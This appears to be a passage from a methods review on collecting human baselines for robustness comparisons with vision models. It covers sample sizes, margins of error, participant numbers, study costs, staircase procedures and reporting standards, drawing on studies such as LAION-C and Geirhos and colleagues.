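Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. People have no equivalent of radar or lidar. Darkening a photograph until nobody can see the pedestrian establishes a limit for human vision, but lidar supplies its own light and may still detect the pedestrian. Testing only the camera would therefore understate what the vehicle can do at night, and it could miss faults in the other sensors. Fog, for example, scatters laser light. Showing people a cloud of lidar points would not reveal how much scattering the vehicle should tolerate, because human drivers never see the road that way.

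Researchers therefore have to compare a person with the complete vehicle in the same physical conditions. They could place a dummy pedestrian at different distances in artificial fog, record when people in the driver's seat notice it and when the vehicle detects it, and calculate a miss rate for each. The people would also need other things to watch for, since someone who expects a pedestrian will spot one sooner than an ordinary driver would.

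## How many human trials are needed and what they cost

Studies that compare people with models have tested anywhere from two people to more than seven thousand. A larger group doesn't always give more answers, because studies differ widely in how long each person works. Hu and colleagues collected 80,000 answers from about 2,000 online workers, while Geirhos and colleagues (2021) collected 85,120 from at most 90 laboratory observers.

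| Study | People | Trials | Time to look | Answer options | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russakovsky and colleagues, 2014 | 2 | 1,758 | No limit | 1,000, with five guesses | Web page |
| Tübingen study, 2018 | Mostly 5 or 6 per distortion | 82,880 | 200 ms | 16 | Laboratory |
| Shankar and colleagues, 2020 | 5 | 10,000 | No limit | 1,000 | Own pace, over 28 days |
| Geirhos and colleagues, 2021 | 4 to 10 per dataset | 85,120 | 200 ms | 16 | Laboratory |
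| Hu and colleagues, 2022 | About 2,000 | 80,000 | 200 ms | 2 | Online |
| Shen and colleagues, 2024 | 7,718 | About 120,000 | 200 ms | 16 | Online |
| *LAION-C*, 2025 | 19 | 11,400 | 2.5 s | 16 | Laboratory |
| Kang and colleagues, 2026 | 153 | 35,136 | 80 ms or own pace | 2 to 5 | Mostly online |

### The margin of error

If an observer gets a share p of n trials right, the 95% margin of error in each direction is

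1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

In *LAION-C*, each student saw 60 pictures at each strength of a distortion. For a student who got half of them right, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so 60 trials are too few to distinguish a student whose true accuracy is 45% from one at 55%. The whole group gave about 380 answers at each strength, which reduces the margin to 5 points.

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many trials. At 50% accuracy, a margin of 10 percentage points takes 96 trials, 5 points takes 384, 2 points takes 2,401 and 1 point takes 9,604. The margin is smaller when accuracy is high, but the formula breaks down near 100%. Someone who gets all 60 pictures right has a calculated margin of zero, although their true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 5%.

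The human data usually limit how precise a comparison can be. LAION-C has 4,368 pictures for each condition (one distortion at one strength), a number chosen so that a 3-point difference between two models would be statistically significant. A model's margin of error is therefore at most 1.5 points. The students' margin in one condition is 5.0 points, so the combined margin is √(5.0² + 1.5²), or 5.2 points, and a 3-point difference between a model and the students would not be significant. Testing the model on more pictures could not bring the combined margin below 5.0 points.

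### More answers or more people

The formula treats every answer as independent, which is wrong when one person gives many of them. A student who is good at seeing through noise will do well on all 60 pictures. Kang and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole participants instead of single answers. For people who had only glimpsed the picture, this gave a margin of 1.7 points, compared with 1.2 from the formula. The roughly 6,000 answers therefore gave about as much information as 3,000 independent ones. A standard deviation of about 6 points in people's true accuracies would produce this difference.

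With k people who do m trials each, and a standard deviation of s between people, the margin on the group's average becomes

1.96 × √( [s² + (p(1 − p) − s²)/m] / k )

Extra trials per person shrink only the term divided by m. At 50% accuracy, with s at 6 points, the results are:

| People | Trials each | Total trials | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60 | 360 | 7.0 points |
| 6 | 600 | 3,600 | 5.1 points |
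| 60 | 6 | 360 | 5.3 points |
| 60 | 60 | 3,600 | 2.2 points |

A total of 360 answers from sixty people estimates the average nearly as well as 3,600 answers from six. With only six people, the margin of error never falls below 4.8 points, however many answers each person gives.

The choice of pictures also adds uncertainty. When Kang and colleagues resampled the pictures instead of the people, the margin of error was again about 1.7 points, and each figure covers only one of the two sources of error. Asking more people about the same fifty pictures doesn't show whether another fifty would have been harder. Testing the model on the same fifty removes part of this uncertainty from the comparison between the model and people.

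The same problem arises when people rate text. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) compared methods that track how each rater behaves across items with one that doesn't. With tracking, the best number of raters rose from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on a set of toxicity ratings. People presumably disagree more about toxicity than about whether a picture shows a dog, so object recognition may need a smaller increase.

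Adding people has its own cost, because each one needs instructions and screening. If that takes f seconds per person and each trial takes t seconds, the cheapest way to reach a given margin in a single condition is for each person to do

m = √( (f/t) × (p(1 − p) − s²)/s² )

trials. Suppose a laboratory spends 30 minutes preparing each person and a trial takes 4.5 seconds. With the same p and s as in the table, the best number is about 165 trials per person. If preparation takes two minutes online and a trial takes two seconds, it is about 64.

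Long runs from each person are still best for questions about individuals. Averaging people with different thresholds gives a psychometric function flatter than any one person's, so researchers should fit the curve to each person separately. Measuring error consistency also requires long runs, because a kappa from a few hundred trials is very uncertain. A safety requirement usually needs more people, especially if it concerns the weakest drivers or readers rather than the average.

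### What each extra condition costs

LAION-C has six distortions at five strengths, which makes 30 conditions. By the simple formula, a 5-point margin of error in every condition requires 11,520 answers, almost exactly the number the researchers collected. The same margin for each of the 16 categories would raise the number of conditions to 480 and the number of answers to about 184,000. The experiment has about 24 answers for each combination of distortion, strength and category, which gives a margin of 20 points.

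A finer scale of distortion also leaves fewer answers for each condition. Shen and colleagues used 14 distortions and 40 intervals of visual change, so their 70,000 answers to distorted pictures average 125 per interval for each distortion. That gives a margin of error of about 9 points at 50% accuracy. So few answers were enough because they fitted a smooth curve, which also uses the answers in neighbouring intervals.

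Based on its published figures, the human trials for *LAION-C* cost roughly 171 euros in base pay. There were 11,400 trials of 4.5 seconds each, including the time to answer, which adds up to just over 14 hours at 12 euros an hour. Collecting one answer for each of the benchmark's 131,040 images would take about 164 hours and cost about 2,000 euros. It would also reduce the margin of error on human accuracy in each condition to 1.5 percentage points, if the answers came from enough people. Measuring error consistency between people requires at least two answers per image, which would at least double the time and the pay.

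Other laboratories have paid similarly little for each answer. Geirhos and colleagues spent 647.50 euros on participants, less than one cent per trial, although some students took course credit instead.

### What the pay leaves out

Covering every LAION-C image once would take 219 students doing 600 trials each. Each student would also need a ten-minute warm-up, a vision check, a consent form and breaks between blocks. If a visit lasted 90 minutes and the laboratory tested one student at a time, testing would take about 330 hours, or eight working weeks. At an assumed 30 euros an hour, an assistant would cost about 9,900 euros, five times the students' base pay.

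The laboratory also needs a darkened cabin, a chin rest and a calibrated research monitor. A bonus of half a dollar for each block in which a student scored above 90% adds a little to the cost. Some sessions produce no usable data, and the LAION-C researchers dropped one of their twenty recruits, who reported extreme tiredness. They also obtained ethics approval, which takes time before testing can start, while Geirhos and colleagues write that their experiment required none. In the 2021 study, someone who did one dataset of 1,280 trials also did 320 practice trials, which added a quarter to their work.

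Hu and colleagues give a much lower estimate, 1,000 seconds for each distortion. They multiply 5,000 answers to distorted pictures by the 0.2 seconds each picture was on the screen. This leaves out the mask, the time people took to answer and the 5,000 answers to undistorted pictures. They compare the result with 600,000 seconds to label a training set of 100,000 images. That figure allows two seconds for each label, so it includes answering time, unlike their estimate for the trials.

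Shen and colleagues, from the same group, later gave a more realistic estimate of about 5.55 hours for a full experiment with 2,000 images and five people per image, or two seconds per answer. Testing one distortion would still take only a thirtieth of the labelling time, but testing eight would take more than a quarter. Even this estimate leaves out the time needed to read the instructions and pass the qualification test. Hu's workers averaged about 40 answers each, which is 80 seconds of work at that pace, so the preparation may well have taken longer than the trials.

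Hu and colleagues gave participants only two answers, "car" and "not car", to stay within their budget. This may not have saved much, because a distortion lowers accuracy only about half as much with two options as with sixteen, and detecting the smaller drop takes roughly three times as many trials.

### A few people in a laboratory

Geirhos and colleagues chose a laboratory so that they could control the timing, screen and viewing distance, test everyone's eyesight, and keep participants from multitasking. If a badly adjusted monitor made a faint picture invisible, for example, the experimenter would record that as a failure of human vision.

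Smith and Little (2018) defend small groups more generally in *Small is beautiful*. They argue that testing more people does not fix weak measurement or poor control, and that each person can serve as a separate replication of the experiment. In their simulations of a response-time study, designs with few people and many trials had more statistical power than designs with many people.

Suppose six people each recognise fewer pictures as noise increases. If noise had no effect and each person's accuracy were equally likely to rise or fall, all six would change in the same direction only about 3% of the time. Each person is compared only with themselves, so it doesn't matter that some see better than others.

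But six out of six is weaker evidence about everyone else. Even if the six were a random sample, the result would be compatible with an effect that only about 61% of people show. With twenty out of twenty, that figure rises to 86%. Students at one university aren't a random sample, though. Smith and Little, quoted in *Replications in Comparative Cognition*, call estimating population values "arguably of secondary concern" for psychology, but it is the main concern for anyone who wants to know how well an average person sees in fog.

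*How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* argues against small studies. A study with too little data usually misses a real effect, and when it does find one, it tends to overestimate the effect's size. Hundreds of trials per person can still give a small group plenty of data about a large effect within each person, so the paper contradicts Smith and Little less than it seems to. The warning applies more to small differences, such as a 3-point gap between people and a model.

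### Many people online

Shen and colleagues used crowd workers to measure the average person's performance and reduce the influence of unusual individuals. Recruiting online is also quick, but many recruits never produce usable data. In the main online study by Kang and colleagues, 188 people passed the first screening and 153 began the experiment. Most of the other 35 couldn't match a credit card to a box on their screen, a step the researchers used to set the picture size. Of those who began, 33 ran out of time and 20 belonged to a pilot, which left 100.

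Recruiting more people doesn't remove the error that careless workers introduce. Suppose attentive people get 80% right on a task with sixteen options, and one worker in ten clicks at random. The group's score falls to 72.6%, whatever its size. Kang and colleagues found one such worker in a later group of 34, with a median response time of 0.1 seconds and accuracy close to guessing. Including that person would have lowered the group's average by about half a point.

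Kang and colleagues ran the same experiment online and with 20 people in a laboratory. In both settings, people did best when they read the question first and looked at the picture for as long as they liked. Timing was more accurate online, where the 80 ms picture stayed up for more than 100 ms on 0.2% of trials, compared with 16% in the laboratory, probably because eye tracking was running in the laboratory browser. A laboratory therefore doesn't guarantee exact timing, although the browser's log would miss some errors in either setting.

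This is encouraging for online studies of ordinary pictures, but it provides little evidence about faint or heavily distorted ones. Comparing the 2021 laboratory study with the 2024 online study can't settle the question because they differ in too many other ways. A direct test would show the 2021 pictures to online workers, with the same exposure and answer options, and compare their scores with the stored laboratory answers.

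Online work can be cheap because the pay is low. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), Mechanical Turk workers received six cents for rating fifteen images, or 0.4 cents per image. At that rate, one answer for every LAION-C image would cost about $524, but someone taking 4.5 seconds per image would earn $3.20 an hour. At the $14 an hour that Kang and colleagues paid, the same answers would cost about $2,300, close to the students' base pay.

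### Ways to save trials

One set of human answers may serve for several distortions that affect people alike. If Shen and colleagues had treated their four kinds of noise as one group and five kinds of blur as another, they would have had to test seven distortions instead of 14, with half as many human trials. They propose finding such groups by showing people pairs of pictures and asking whether both have the same distortion. They estimate that this takes about five minutes, compared with 5.55 hours for the full experiment.

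A short test can easily miss a real difference. In 20 comparisons, a person has to get 15 right to do significantly better than guessing, and someone whose true accuracy is 65% would do that only about a quarter of the time. Two distortions can also look different but be equally hard, as Shen and colleagues point out, so the test would miss some savings.

Adaptive procedures choose each distortion strength from the person's earlier answers. In a common version called a staircase, the distortion gets stronger after two correct answers in a row and weaker after any mistake. It settles near the strength where the person is right about 71% of the time, because the chance of two correct answers in a row is then one half. Most trials then fall near the threshold, where they are most informative. If accuracy drops by 5 points for each step of noise, 100 trials at 50% accuracy locate the threshold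 with a standard error of one step. Where accuracy is 95% and drops by only half a point per step, the standard error from 100 trials is more than four steps.

A staircase measures one point on the curve, so it won't show whether a model fails abruptly while people fail gradually. Each person also sees a different mix of pictures and distortion strengths, which makes error consistency hard to calculate. An experimenter who wants only a threshold can accept both limits.

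Reusing old human answers saves the most. Geirhos and colleagues published their pictures, human answers and scoring code, so testing another model needs no new human trials. Participants' pay in the original study came to about 12 euros for each of the 52 models tested. But the old answers were collected with a set exposure time and set answer options, which may not suit a newer model. Hu and colleagues say that human results carry over only to pictures of the same kind, such as road scenes from one region taken with similar cameras.

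Model predictions are a poor substitute for human trials. Kang and colleagues asked twelve models to predict what a person would answer under each of four viewing conditions, such as an 80 ms glimpse. The instructions changed between 9 and 60% of the models' answers, but the models' accuracy varied by at most 3 points across the conditions, compared with 14 points for people. On average, the predictions were further from the human answers than the models' ordinary answers were.

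A model can still reduce the number of human trials if people check it on a random sample. The simplest estimate of human accuracy is

average prediction for all pictures + average of (human result − prediction) for the sampled pictures

Suppose a model predicts that people will recognise 70% of 1,000 pictures. On a sample of 100 of them, it predicts 65%, but people recognise only 55%. Subtracting this 10-point error from 70% gives an estimate of 60% for the whole set. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) simulates this kind of design, with predictions for 2,000 items and between 250 and 1,250 human judgements.

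How much this saves depends on how well the predictions track people's successes and failures. If the correlation is r and there are many more predictions than human answers, the best version of the method saves about r² of the trials. In the study by Kang and colleagues, the closest match between a model's errors and people's was a kappa of about 0.4. A correlation of that size would save only about 16% of the trials.

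Using a model to correct people's answers is riskier. In *Beyond Top Activations*, people judged images to test explanations of what single units in a network respond to. Combining their ratings with a model's prediction cut the best number of raters per image from two to one. That works when the aim is to find the right label, but a robustness baseline is meant to measure people's mistakes. The correction would remove some of those mistakes and make people look more like the model.

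### Reporting the human side

In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) drew up a checklist for designing, running and reporting human baselines and used it to review 115 of them. The baselines come from evaluations of foundation models (large, general-purpose models), so the review covers far more than vision or robustness. According to the paper's lay summary, most of the comparisons "aren't very trustworthy". Many tested too few people, or gave people and models tasks that were not really the same.

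*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, has requirements that would also suit perception studies. A report should state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the researchers recruited them. It should describe the testing conditions, including any resources people could use, and list every difference between the human test and the model's. If there is no human baseline, the report should explain why.

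For tests with pictures, Kang and colleagues would add the exposure time, the size and resolution of the image, the viewing distance, the answer format, the number of people per item and how much they agreed. Current practice falls far short of this. Of the 49 benchmark reports in their audit that had a human baseline, 28 gave a score but not the number of people who produced it.
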